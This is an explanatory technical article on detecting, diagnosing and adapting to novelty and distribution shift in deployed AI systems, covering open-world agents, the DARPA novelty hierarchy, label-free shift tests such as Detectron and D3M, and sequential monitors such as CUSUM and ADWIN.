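# Detecting, Diagnosing and Adapting to Novelty in Deployed AI Systems

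## What counts as novelty, and what an agent has to do about it

A deployed AI system depends on assumptions about the world it works in. A medical classifier depends on new patients resembling those in its training data, and a warehouse robot depends on its wheels gripping the floor as they did during testing. Novelty is a change in the world that violates such an assumption, whether the assumption comes from the system's design, its training or the strategy it is following. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers mostly study novelty in models that receive data and return predictions. Researchers on planning and autonomous agents study it in systems that act, and they use the term "open worlds". Both groups work on much the same task: noticing the change, working out what it is, and getting back to acceptable performance.

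*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that complete tasks in a computer terminal by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the output. In the paper's example, a successful strategy writes a file to a directory called /workspace. The strategy relies on the directory accepting new files, which the instructions don't guarantee. When the directory becomes read-only, the old commands no longer work, although the task and the test for passing it are unchanged.

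Detection is deciding that a change has occurred. An error message is evidence of one, though a mistyped path would produce an error too. Characterisation, which many authors call diagnosis, is identifying what changed, in terms that can guide a response: the directory has lost write permission, as opposed to the disk being full or the directory having moved. Adaptation is regaining performance, here by restoring write access and then finishing the task. (A careful diagnosis would also cover whether somebody locked the directory on purpose, since that bears on which repair is acceptable.)

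In practice, an agent can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. In one of the test tasks that Singh and colleagues built, the agent had to pack two log files into an archive with no directory names in front of them, while a hidden setting made the archiving program add the prefix "raw/" to each name. Two runs of the same model both hit a failed extraction and saw the prefix. One run suspected an inherited setting, cleared it and finished the task. The other recognised that the names were wrong, but repeated the same command and stopped. This second run detected the problem without diagnosing it, because Singh and colleagues require an agent to identify the changed condition well enough to explain the problem and guide a response, and restating the symptom does not count. An agent can also succeed after an incomplete diagnosis. In another task, a script would not start because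 its first line contained a stray invisible character. The agent guessed that the cause was a wrong program path or Windows line endings and never inspected the character, but it got the script running by launching it in a different way.

An agent can sometimes succeed on a guess, but characterisation is still a task of its own because novelties that look the same can need different responses. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle that keeps veering to the right. If a cross-current is the cause, the vehicle needs a controller that takes currents into account. If the propeller is misaligned, it needs a new model of what the propeller does. The veering alone is not enough to tell which. Langley therefore separates a monitoring element, which compares observations with expectations, from a diagnostic element,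 which generates and weighs hypotheses about the cause, and a repair element, which revises only the expertise at fault. Ted Senator, who managed the programme at the US defence research agency DARPA behind much of the open-world work, put the tasks in the same order in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) and added a final one, updating the system's model of the world. Without that update, an agent that finds a way around the locked directory will face the same problem the next time.

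### Closed worlds and open worlds

Most AI research has assumed a closed world, in which designers know every task-relevant concept in advance. The agent may still be uncertain about particular objects or how often they occur. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that needs to cross a river when the bridge has just closed. If the car has no concept of a car ferry, searching over the roads and bridges it knows will not get it across. It could still cross without detecting anything unknown if a detour happened to lead straight onto the ferry, but if there is only a road sign suggesting the ferry, the car has to detect the unfamiliar thing and probably characterise it as well.

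When a disease absent from the training data appears in medical images, a closed-world classifier assigns it to one of the diseases it has learned, as Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) note in *Introduction to open-world AI*. The system should instead flag an unknown class and then learn it.

Open-world researchers have settled on a demanding interpretation of what it means to give up the closed-world assumption. In Langley's formulation, an agent starts with expertise that works acceptably over some range of environments. It then gets limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes degrade its performance. It must work out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance.

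Each condition rules out an easier problem. If the change were announced, the agent wouldn't need to detect it, and if it were slow, there would be time to collect data and retrain. With unlimited experience, reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) might well be enough, but Langley points out that it needs millions of repeated runs, which is impractical for a physical vehicle without a simulator. Starting again from nothing is also wasteful, since most of the old expertise still holds and the world may change again next month. Holder and colleagues also exclude the way companies update self-driving cars, where a large fleet of initially equivalent vehicles gathers data and developers retrain the model and release a new version. An open-world agent has to recognise the novelty and adapt to it by itself, in real time. Langley does assume that the changes are reasonably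 stable, since otherwise the revised expertise would be out of date before the agent could use it.

These conditions define a research problem, and not every deployment meets them. Many predictive models become less accurate over months while an engineering team maintains them. The team still has to know that something changed and what it was, and the statistical tradition has more precise terms for changes in data.

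### Changes in the data

A distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data met in deployment. Write X for the inputs to a model and Y for the outcome it predicts. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is given the input. P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(X|Y) is how likely each input is given the outcome. The types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

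In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a clinic's model uses age to predict a patient's risk of falling, and the clinic takes on a retirement home. Its patients are now older, but an eighty-year-old is as likely to fall as before. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, more of the clinic's patients have flu in winter, but flu causes the same symptoms as before. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with the names of soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States. It also mentions diagnostic criteria for mental illness, where a revision can change the correct label for a patient who has not changed. Concept shift is perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models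 that track what students know. The reason is that P(Y|X) is what a predictive model estimates.

These kinds of shift are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest, as the flu example shows. Suppose that 5% of patients have flu in autumn and 20% in winter, and that fever occurs in 80% of flu patients and 10% of everyone else. In autumn 13.5% of patients have a fever, and about 30% of those have flu. In winter 24% have a fever, and 67% of those have flu. This is a pure label shift, because the rate of fever among patients with and without flu, P(X|Y), stayed fixed. But P(X) changed, so it looks like covariate shift to anyone watching only the inputs, and P(Y|X) changed too, which looks like concept shift to anyone watching only the predictions. This is why stricter definitions of concept shift, such as the one in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), also require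 P(X) to stay the same. That paper, on estimating the proportions of classes in a network, describes the difference between covariate and label shift as subtle.

Shifts can also occur together. For example, the clinic might take on the retirement home during flu season. Theorists call this combination factorizable joint shift, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that it arises when a covariate shift and a label shift follow one another in either order. The paper also notes a standing criticism that methods assuming exactly one of the two shifts are too narrow for common practical tasks.

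### Changes around an agent that acts

The shifts above apply to a model whose predictions do not affect the data it receives next. An agent's choices affect which situations it meets, so its inputs depend partly on its own strategy. An agent also relies on more assumptions that can fail. The transitions, meaning what happens after a given action in a given state, may change, as when the underwater vehicle enters a strong current and the same thrust carries it somewhere else. The available actions may change, as when unfamiliar kelp fouls the propeller. The observations may change while what they represent stays the same, as when distorted sonar reflections misplace a rock that has not moved. The goals of the agent or of others around it may also change.

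Singh and colleagues sort changes in a terminal along similar lines, into perception (what the agent observes), control (how it can act), constraints (what it may do) and dynamics (how the environment responds). They keep the goal fixed so that a drop in performance reflects the changed surroundings. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) uses a coarser division. It separates changes to an environment's dynamics from changes to the process that generates scenarios, including their starting states and performance criteria. In this scheme, a change in how often each starting state occurs is closest to covariate shift.

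The most widely used classification is the novelty hierarchy from the DARPA programme. Holder and colleagues give its final version, which has eight types in three groups, and illustrate each with an example from chess.

| Group | Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Single entities | Agents | Other agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
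| Single entities | Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Multiple entities | Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one's own |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Features independent of any particular entity | Every three turns all pieces move forward one square |
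| Complex phenomena | Goals | The objectives of other agents | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| Complex phenomena | Events | Series of changes that no agent directly causes at each step | Captured pieces return after a delay |

In the table, "actions" means the actions of others. No row covers a loss of the agent's own abilities, although an earlier list of nine types, which Langley reports, included "capabilities". The types describe what a change affects in the world, which is a poor guide to how much trouble it causes. An opponent who thinks for longer may cause a chess program no trouble. Swapping the rooks and bishops would cause severe problems for a program that plays its first ten moves from memory, but much less trouble for one that works out every move from the current position.

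### Novel to whom

The chess programs rely on different things, so the same change defeats one and barely affects the other. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, turn this observation into definitions. At each moment the world is in some state w. The agent never has access to w, only to an observation x that a "perceptual operator" (the sensors and any processing outside the agent) produces from w. From x and its current internal state, the agent computes a new internal state and an action. Someone outside the agent keeps a record E of all the world states the agent has met so far. The theory also needs a dissimilarity function D, which measures how different two states are for the task, and a threshold δ below which differences do not matter.

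A new state w′ is then a *world novelty* if it is too far from everything in the record, that is, if

min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w in E.

It is an *observation novelty* if the same holds after both states have passed through the perceptual operator, using a separate dissimilarity measure and threshold for observations. It is an *agent novelty* if the agent cannot match the observation to any of its known internal states, or assigns it to a state reserved for unfamiliar observations. The three need not occur together. A world novelty that makes no difference to the observations is imperceptible, and the agent cannot react to it directly. If the agent fails to register a novelty in the world or in its observations, the novelty is ignored, which may or may not do harm. The harm is measured by regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action.

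They tried the scheme on CartPole, a standard control problem in which an agent keeps a hinged pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The world state also includes gravity, the pole's length, the strength of the push and any sideways force on the cart, which are hidden from the agent. Their near-optimal agent uses fixed values for everything hidden, simulates one step ahead for each possible push, and picks the push that should bring the pole closest to upright. They then ran it in worlds where the hidden values differed from those in its simulation.

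When the real push was stronger or weaker than the agent assumed, its prediction error grew with the gap, but its performance barely suffered. Changes to gravity and pole length had the same effects, except at extremes such as a push too weak to counter gravity. A sideways force, however, reduced performance, and stronger forces reduced it more. According to the paper, this is because a sideways force changes which push is correct. One can add that gravity mostly changes how fast the pole falls, not which side it falls towards, so the right response to a pole leaning right is the same under strong gravity as under weak. This is one agent in a toy problem, so the result doesn't show how often real changes are harmless. But it does show that an agent's predictions can fail while its strategy still works, so a monitor that tracks prediction error and one that tracks performance will sometimes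 correctly give different results for the same event.

Goel and colleagues make novelty depend even more on the agent. Something is novel to an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive a representation of it from what it knows. A mass spectrometer, for example, is novel to the patient but routine to the doctor. They classify novelties by how they affect the agent's plans. In their running example, an agent must craft a pogo stick in a Minecraft-like game, and an unknown character, a supplier, appears.

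- The supplier is a *prohibitive* novelty if no plan can succeed without taking it into account.
- It is *beneficial* if dealing with it makes a shorter plan possible.
- It is a *nuisance* if it offers no gain and blocks nothing.

They also define an *obstructive* novelty, which makes one of the agent's actions fail. It matters only if the plan uses that action. The read-only directory is of this sort: an agent that had always written its files elsewhere would never run into it. (Readers of both papers should watch the word "nuisance", which Boult and colleagues use for cases where the regret computed from the world and the regret computed from observations disagree.)

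A serious objection to defining novelty by what each agent has experienced and knows is that two agents with different histories never face the same novelty, so nobody can compare them. Molineaux and colleagues raise this objection and define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of the agent. Their definition suits a fair test, which has to be the same for every agent, but it also includes changes that make no difference to any agent taking the test. Singh and colleagues found a workable compromise. They alter the environment in the same way for all agents, but choose alterations that break an assumption behind a strategy known to succeed. They derived all the alterations from the strategies of one model, GPT-5.5, so they checked whether other models would encounter them too. Across seven models and three sets of tasks, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs touched the altered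 component, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it. Terminal agents evidently rely on much the same things, though this may not hold where strategies are more varied. Comparing agents hardly matters for a system already in deployment, because its operators want to know which of that system's own assumptions has failed.

### Noise and the single odd input

Some variation violates no assumption. Every CartPole trial starts with the pole at a slightly different angle, and Boult and colleagues design their dissimilarity function to treat different starts in the same world as identical. Rare inputs can also be part of normal variation. Something that occurs once in a thousand cases will turn up about ten times in ten thousand without any shift, so one strange input is weak evidence that a distribution has changed. A distribution can also change without producing any strange inputs, as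 in the clinic's flu season, when each patient looks ordinary.

Faults in observation are harder to classify. Boult and colleagues describe a camera pointed at a familiar, static scene when a transmission glitch corrupts the picture. They call this *faux novelty*, because the observation is new but the world has not changed. The label suits a momentary glitch but fits a permanently scratched lens poorly, even though the scratch also meets the definition. Langley counts changes in perception among the changes an agent must adapt to. A permanent change in a sensor violates an assumption behind the system's training, and the system needs repair as much as if the scene had changed. Some cases fall in between. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) describes a hypothetical drone over the Amazon rainforest whose camera controller occasionally short-circuits because of the humidity.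 Any one of these failures would pass for noise, but their cause persists as long as the drone stays in the forest.

Persistence is the most useful sign that an observation is new rather than noisy, and it takes more than one observation to establish. The first image of a new disease may look no stranger than a smudged image of an old one. A classifier can only wait for more images or refer the case to a doctor, but an agent that can act can test for persistence by repeating the action. If a write to /workspace fails and a retry succeeds, the fault was temporary. If the retry fails in the same way, something has probably changed, and a third identical attempt will add very little information.

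## Detecting a change in input data without labels

To find out whether a model has become less accurate, its operators have to compare its predictions with the correct answers, called labels. In deployment, labels are often late or missing. For example, the hospital model in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so nobody can confirm a prediction of survival for two weeks. In other applications, a label exists only if an expert produces it, as when a pathologist examines a tissue slide. In both cases, the model's inputs are available immediately.

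Without labels, a monitor compares a reference sample, from a period or place in which the model worked acceptably, with a recent sample from deployment. It can compare the inputs themselves or the model's outputs, such as how often the model predicts each class and how confident it is. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of medical AI systems, describes both kinds of comparison. The underlying method is the two-sample test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

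### A two-sample test, step by step

A test might compare 1,000 reference images with 200 recent ones. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and many tests lose power when each item has that many dimensions. The first step is therefore to reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers. Principal components analysis does this by keeping the combinations of pixels that vary most across the training images. An autoencoder does it with a neural network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) used these methods to reduce images to 32 numbers. Any reduction discards information, and the test will miss a shift that affects only what was discarded.

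The next step is to compute a statistic that measures how different the two samples are. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic treats each of the 32 features separately. It is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of a sample with values no greater than z. If 60% of the reference values are at most 0.5 but 45% of the recent ones are, Z is at least 0.15. Each of the 32 tests can raise a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. They then report a change only if at least one feature shows a gap that chance would produce less than 0.16% of the time (5% divided by 32).

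Testing features one at a time can miss a change in how they vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all of them at once. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two items, and a common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ). This equals 1 for identical items and approaches 0 for distant ones, and σ sets what counts as distant. For m reference items x and n recent items u, the estimate is

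MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(uᵢ, uⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, uⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out pairs of an item with itself. The formula adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both samples come from one distribution, a recent image resembles a reference image as much as it resembles another recent one, and the terms cancel on average.

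They rarely cancel exactly, so the test needs a threshold. A permutation test pools all 1,200 images, splits them at random into groups of 1,000 and 200, and recomputes the statistic. Any difference between the shuffled groups is due to chance. The test repeats this perhaps a thousand times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The monitor raises an alarm if the statistic for the real samples is above that threshold. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, so a monitor that repeats the test every day has a higher chance of raising at least one false alarm.

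### Testing the classifier's own outputs

A deployed classifier already reduces each input to a few numbers, namely its probabilities for the classes. An earlier paper co-written by Lipton gave a reason to test these outputs. Under label shift the inputs typical of each class stay the same, so the classifier makes the same mix of predictions for each class as before. The overall rate of prediction i is then

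P(prediction i) = Σⱼ P(prediction i | class j) · P(class j)

If the matrix of P(prediction i | class j) is invertible, different mixtures of classes always produce different mixtures of predictions. In the flu example, a model that predicts flu for anyone with a fever would predict it for a fraction 0.1 + 0.7q of all patients, where q is the fraction who have flu, so any change in q would change the fraction of flu predictions.

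The proof covers only label shift. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether the method works more widely, using images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). They altered the test data in ten ways, which included adding noise, rotating and zooming the images, making changes designed to fool the classifier, and removing images from one class. They also varied the share of images affected, and ran each test at the 5% significance level on between 10 and 10,000 images.

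Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the class probabilities detected 19% of the shifts with 10 images, 47% with 100 and 70% with 1,000. The same tests on raw pixels detected 3%, 36% and 54%. MMD detected at most 61% with 1,000 images, so testing features one by one did at least as well as testing them jointly, despite the severe correction. Using only the predicted class instead of the probabilities lowered detection with 1,000 images to 46%. A classifier trained to tell reference images from recent ones, which has to use half of the images for training, detected 21% of the shifts with 100 images. The class probabilities probably did well because there are few of them and because training had made them sensitive to the features that distinguish the classes.

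However, these averages combine very different detection rates. With 200 images, the tests on class probabilities detected heavy noise 67% of the time but the removal of images from one class only 7% of the time. That removal is a label shift, the one case where the proof applies. The proof guarantees that the distribution of predictions changes, but detecting a small change still takes a large sample.

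Later results were weaker on small samples. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) used three shifts in data that had not been deliberately altered: CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of photographs meant to resemble CIFAR-10; Camelyon17, tissue slides from different hospitals; and heart-disease records from several health systems. With 50 inputs, tests on the classifier's outputs detected these shifts 12%, 87% and 46% of the time, respectively. None of the other established methods did best on all three. Testing the outputs is still a sensible default where thousands of inputs arrive each day, since it needs no new model, but it can't be relied on to find a subtle shift in a few dozen cases.

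### A shifted batch and a single strange input

A two-sample test evaluates a batch of inputs, so a doctor cannot use its result to determine whether the model can handle the next patient. Out-of-distribution scoring instead gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is, and the system rejects or refers inputs with scores beyond a threshold. A simple score is the classifier's highest class probability, where a low value is a warning. Other methods estimate how probable the input is under the training distribution, or measure how far its representation inside the network is from those of the training examples.

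A batch test can miss a few strange inputs among many ordinary ones. With 100 images, Rabanser and colleagues' tests on class probabilities detected 64% of shifts when every image was altered, but 25% when only 10% of the images were. They suggest outlier detection for such cases. However, scoring one input at a time can miss a shift in which every input looks normal, as in the clinic's flu season. For example, Ginsberg and colleagues' classifier was markedly less accurate on photographs from CIFAR-10.1, but when they tested batches of 50 of these using scores based on distance from the training data, they detected the shift 4% of the time, no better than the 5% expected by chance.

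Confidence scores can also mislead because a model can be confidently wrong. Guan and colleagues warn that a single extreme laboratory result or unreadable image can produce a confident error. Ginsberg and colleagues cite a large comparison in which every method of estimating a model's uncertainty became less reliable as the shift grew. A hospital could reasonably use scores to refer individual cases to a doctor and batch tests to decide when to re-examine the model.

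### Harmless alarms and undetected failures

Both kinds of monitor measure how much the inputs have changed, which is a poor guide to how much accuracy has changed. Suppose a model predicts a disease from one blood marker, and the marker is raised in half of the patients in the reference period. The model is right for 88% of patients with a raised marker and 90% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 89%. A clinic compares the share of raised markers in two samples of equal size, using a standard test at the 5% significance level.

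| Situation | Patients with raised marker | Model accuracy | Chance of alarm, 1,000 patients per sample | Chance of alarm, 100,000 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 89.00% | 5% | 5% |
| Slightly different patients | 51% | 88.98% | 7% | 99% |
| New diagnostic guideline | 50% | 69.00% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, the share of raised markers increases by one percentage point, which lowers the model's accuracy by 0.02 points. With 100,000 patients in each sample, an alarm is almost certain. The alarm is correct, because the distribution has changed, but the model needs no repair. In the third row, a new guideline alters the diagnosis of many patients with a raised marker, and the model is now right for only 48% of them. This is a pure concept shift, which leaves P(X) unchanged, so the monitor raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate, however large the samples are.

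Testing the model's outputs would not help either. The model computes its outputs from the inputs alone, so if the input distribution stays fixed, the output distribution does too. Ginsberg and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is the only kind one can identify without labels. Their conclusion holds for pure concept shift but is slightly too strong overall, since a label shift usually changes the inputs as well, as in the flu example.

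Harmless shifts also occur in standard datasets. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between MNIST's own training and test images, which were supposedly split at random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, and a test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They found a similar result with a collection of photographed objects when they trained on one range of viewing angles and tested on the other. To check whether a shift is harmful, they proposed getting true labels for the recent inputs that look least like the reference sample and measuring accuracy on those. This check still requires some labels, but far fewer than labelling the whole sample.

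### Tests aimed at harmful shift

Researchers have tried to assess harm without labels by measuring whether the training data still determine the predictions. Suppose a model was trained only on patients under 60. Many other models would fit the same data equally well. Their predictions would mostly match for a 50-year-old but could differ widely for an 80-year-old, because the training data don't determine the prediction at that age.

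Ginsberg and colleagues built a test called the Detectron on this idea. They train a second model on the original training data, with an added reward for disagreeing with the deployed model on a batch of N new inputs. Each disagreement is weighted 1/(N+1), so disagreeing on the entire batch counts for less than getting one more training example right. The second model should therefore disagree only where doing so doesn't reduce its accuracy on the training data. The researchers then train up to four more models to disagree on the remaining inputs, and record the share of the batch on which any of these models disagreed with the deployed one. Models can disagree on ordinary data too, so the researchers repeat the procedure on 100 batches held out from the original distribution. The test raises an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those batches. A variant compares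 the entropy of the models' averaged predictions, which is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly over the classes.

The Detectron must train new models for every batch, and it needs the original training data at deployment, which privacy rules may forbid. D3M, by Nguyen and colleagues, avoids both. Its final layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs, and the monitor samples many alternative sets of predictions for the batch from this distribution. The monitor then finds the set that disagrees most with the model's average prediction and compares that disagreement with values stored before deployment. The table gives the detection rates of these tests with 10 and 50 inputs.

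| Test and false-alarm level | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 50) | Camelyon17 (10 / 50) | Heart disease (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs, 5% | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| Detectron, disagreement, 5% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% | 24% / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy, 5% | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |
| D3M, 10% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% | 38% / 69% |

The Detectron clearly beats tests on the classifier's outputs at these sample sizes. D3M is harder to rank. Nguyen and colleagues set their false-alarm level at 10%, but they compare D3M with Detectron rates identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for 5%, so the comparison is biased in D3M's favour. D3M's results also varied a great deal between runs. For 20 heart patients, the mean detection rate was 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

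All three shifts in the table reduce accuracy, so the rates don't measure how often a test raises an alarm over a harmless shift. Nguyen and colleagues examined that with their hospital model, which they trained on records from before 2018 and ran on successive half-years of later records. The patients changed over that time, but performance hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, and fewer than the other methods they tested. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that range. Performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the shift, as did the other methods.

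Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how the Detectron rewards disagreement when there are more than two classes. The reward pushes the second model to spread its probability evenly over all the classes that the deployed model did not choose. With five classes, that probability is split four ways, so the original class can remain the most probable even where it would have been better to disagree. Their replacement penalises only the probability of the original class. On heart-disease records with five levels of severity, it raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. This area is the probability that a shifted batch scores higher than an unshifted one, so it isn't comparable with the detection rates in the table.

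All three methods assume that the relation between input and outcome stays the same, so they would miss a new diagnostic guideline, as a simple input test would. Even when that assumption holds, disagreement shows only that the training data do not determine the answer, and the deployed model may still be right about the 80-year-olds.

Nguyen and colleagues try to close this gap by proving that enough disagreement implies lower accuracy, but the proof depends on a condition that cannot be met. Disagreement must rise by at least twice an upper bound on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, plus twice an error term. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement cannot rise by more than the distance itself. The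 support for these tests therefore comes from the experiments. They also identify a situation in which D3M fails. If the alternative models can disagree with the deployed one at least as much on the old data as on the new, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate however many inputs arrive. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

### Adding a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that label-free monitors depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model's calibration (how well its stated probabilities match actual frequencies). Their monitor combines many unlabelled inputs with a few labelled ones. A second model supplies provisional labels, which the monitor uses to compute an apparent error rate. It then corrects this rate using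 the true labels. For example, if the apparent error rate is 12%, but the true rate on the labelled inputs is three points higher than the apparent one, the estimate becomes 15%. The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance.

In one experiment, noise was gradually added to CIFAR-10 images, with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images available at each step. The error passed the tolerated level at step 600. A monitor using both kinds of images raised an alarm at about step 760, and one using only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A monitor using only the unlabelled images raised no alarm during the experiment. In a test on a language model that answers questions, the error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor using both kinds of data raised an alarm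 at about step 500, and the one using only labelled data at about step 530. Adding unlabelled data made the alarm only modestly earlier, and most of the benefit over a label-free monitor came from having some true labels.

Because of those labels, the limit on false alarms also holds for any kind of shift, however poor the provisional labels are. The monitor can detect a concept shift, such as one caused by a new guideline, because the true labels would change even if the patients stayed the same. But the labels have to be recent. For the 14-day mortality model, confirmed survivals are always at least two weeks old, so the monitor could not correct its estimate for today's patients until at least two weeks later.

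## Monitoring over time: detection delay against false alarms

Operators may use a model for years and will want to check it regularly. If they run a two-sample test at the 5% level every day on fresh, independent data and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test, repeated without end, will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is stable. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the problem in evaluation pipelines, where a language model judges the output of another system. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

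One remedy is a stricter daily test. Dividing 5% by 30 gives a level of about 0.17% a day, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a 30-day month to at most 5%. For monitoring with no end date, the operators would have to divide the 5% among infinitely many tests, for instance in shares proportional to 1/i² for the i-th test. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tried this on accumulating data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They got looser bounds than with methods designed for continuous monitoring, because the correction ignores how much successive tests overlap. If each test instead uses only that day's data, a small drop in accuracy may never be significant on any one day, even though two weeks of data would make it plain.

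### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a procedure that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It carries evidence over from one case to the next. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases, and its operators want to know quickly if that rises to 15%. After each labelled case, CUSUM computes the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the higher error rate explains the result:

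- for a wrong prediction, ln(0.15/0.05) = +1.099
- for a correct prediction, ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.111

It adds this value ℓ to a running score that can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h

About ten correct predictions cancel one error. At a 5% error rate there are 19 correct predictions for every error, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 15% there are fewer than six, so it climbs. Without the floor at zero, the score would fall far below zero during a long good period and would have to climb back before it could signal a change.

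After the change, each case adds on average 0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.111 = 0.070 nats, a nat being a unit of evidence on the natural-log scale. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between the new and old distributions, and dividing the threshold by it gives the approximate delay. The threshold also controls false alarms. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if h = ln(A), the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least A. Together these give the general rule

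delay ≈ ln(A) / D

| Error rate after the change | Evidence per case (nats) | Delay if A = 1,000 | Delay if A = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.021 | about 330 cases | about 450 cases |
| 15% | 0.070 | about 100 cases | about 130 cases |
| 30% | 0.324 | about 21 cases | about 28 cases |

Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 33 cases to the delay in the second row. Over those cases, the model makes about three more errors than it would have made before the change. The size of the change affects the delay much more. For small changes, D grows roughly with the square of the change, so halving the rise from ten points to five more than triples the delay. A change that affects only some of the inputs is slow to detect for a similar reason, since most cases carry no evidence of it. Farran's monitor, which tracks whether a model's stated probabilities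 remain accurate, took substantially longer to detect such local drift in a standard simulation.

CUSUM's main weakness is that its user has to specify both error rates. With the values above, the score rises on average only if the true error rate exceeds 9.2%. If the rate went from 5% to 8%, each case would still lower the score on average, and an alarm would depend on a chance run of errors. The user could set the higher rate to 8% instead, but would then detect larger changes more slowly.

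### Adaptive windows and gradual drift

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, does not need either rate. It keeps a window of recent results. After each new result it tries splitting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, at many different points. It declares a change, and drops old results, if the averages of the two parts differ by more than

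ε = √[ ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ], where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The window therefore grows while nothing changes, which makes its average more precise, and shrinks after a change, which removes outdated results. The user chooses only δ, which limits the chance of a wrong cut at each step but not the total chance over a long deployment.

This flexibility makes detection slower. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 15% after 10,000 stable cases, and δ is 5%, ADWIN needs about 730 new cases before a ten-point gap exceeds ε. With a version of the formula that uses the low variance of rare errors, it needs about 280. CUSUM needs 100 to 130, but only because someone specified in advance what change it should detect.

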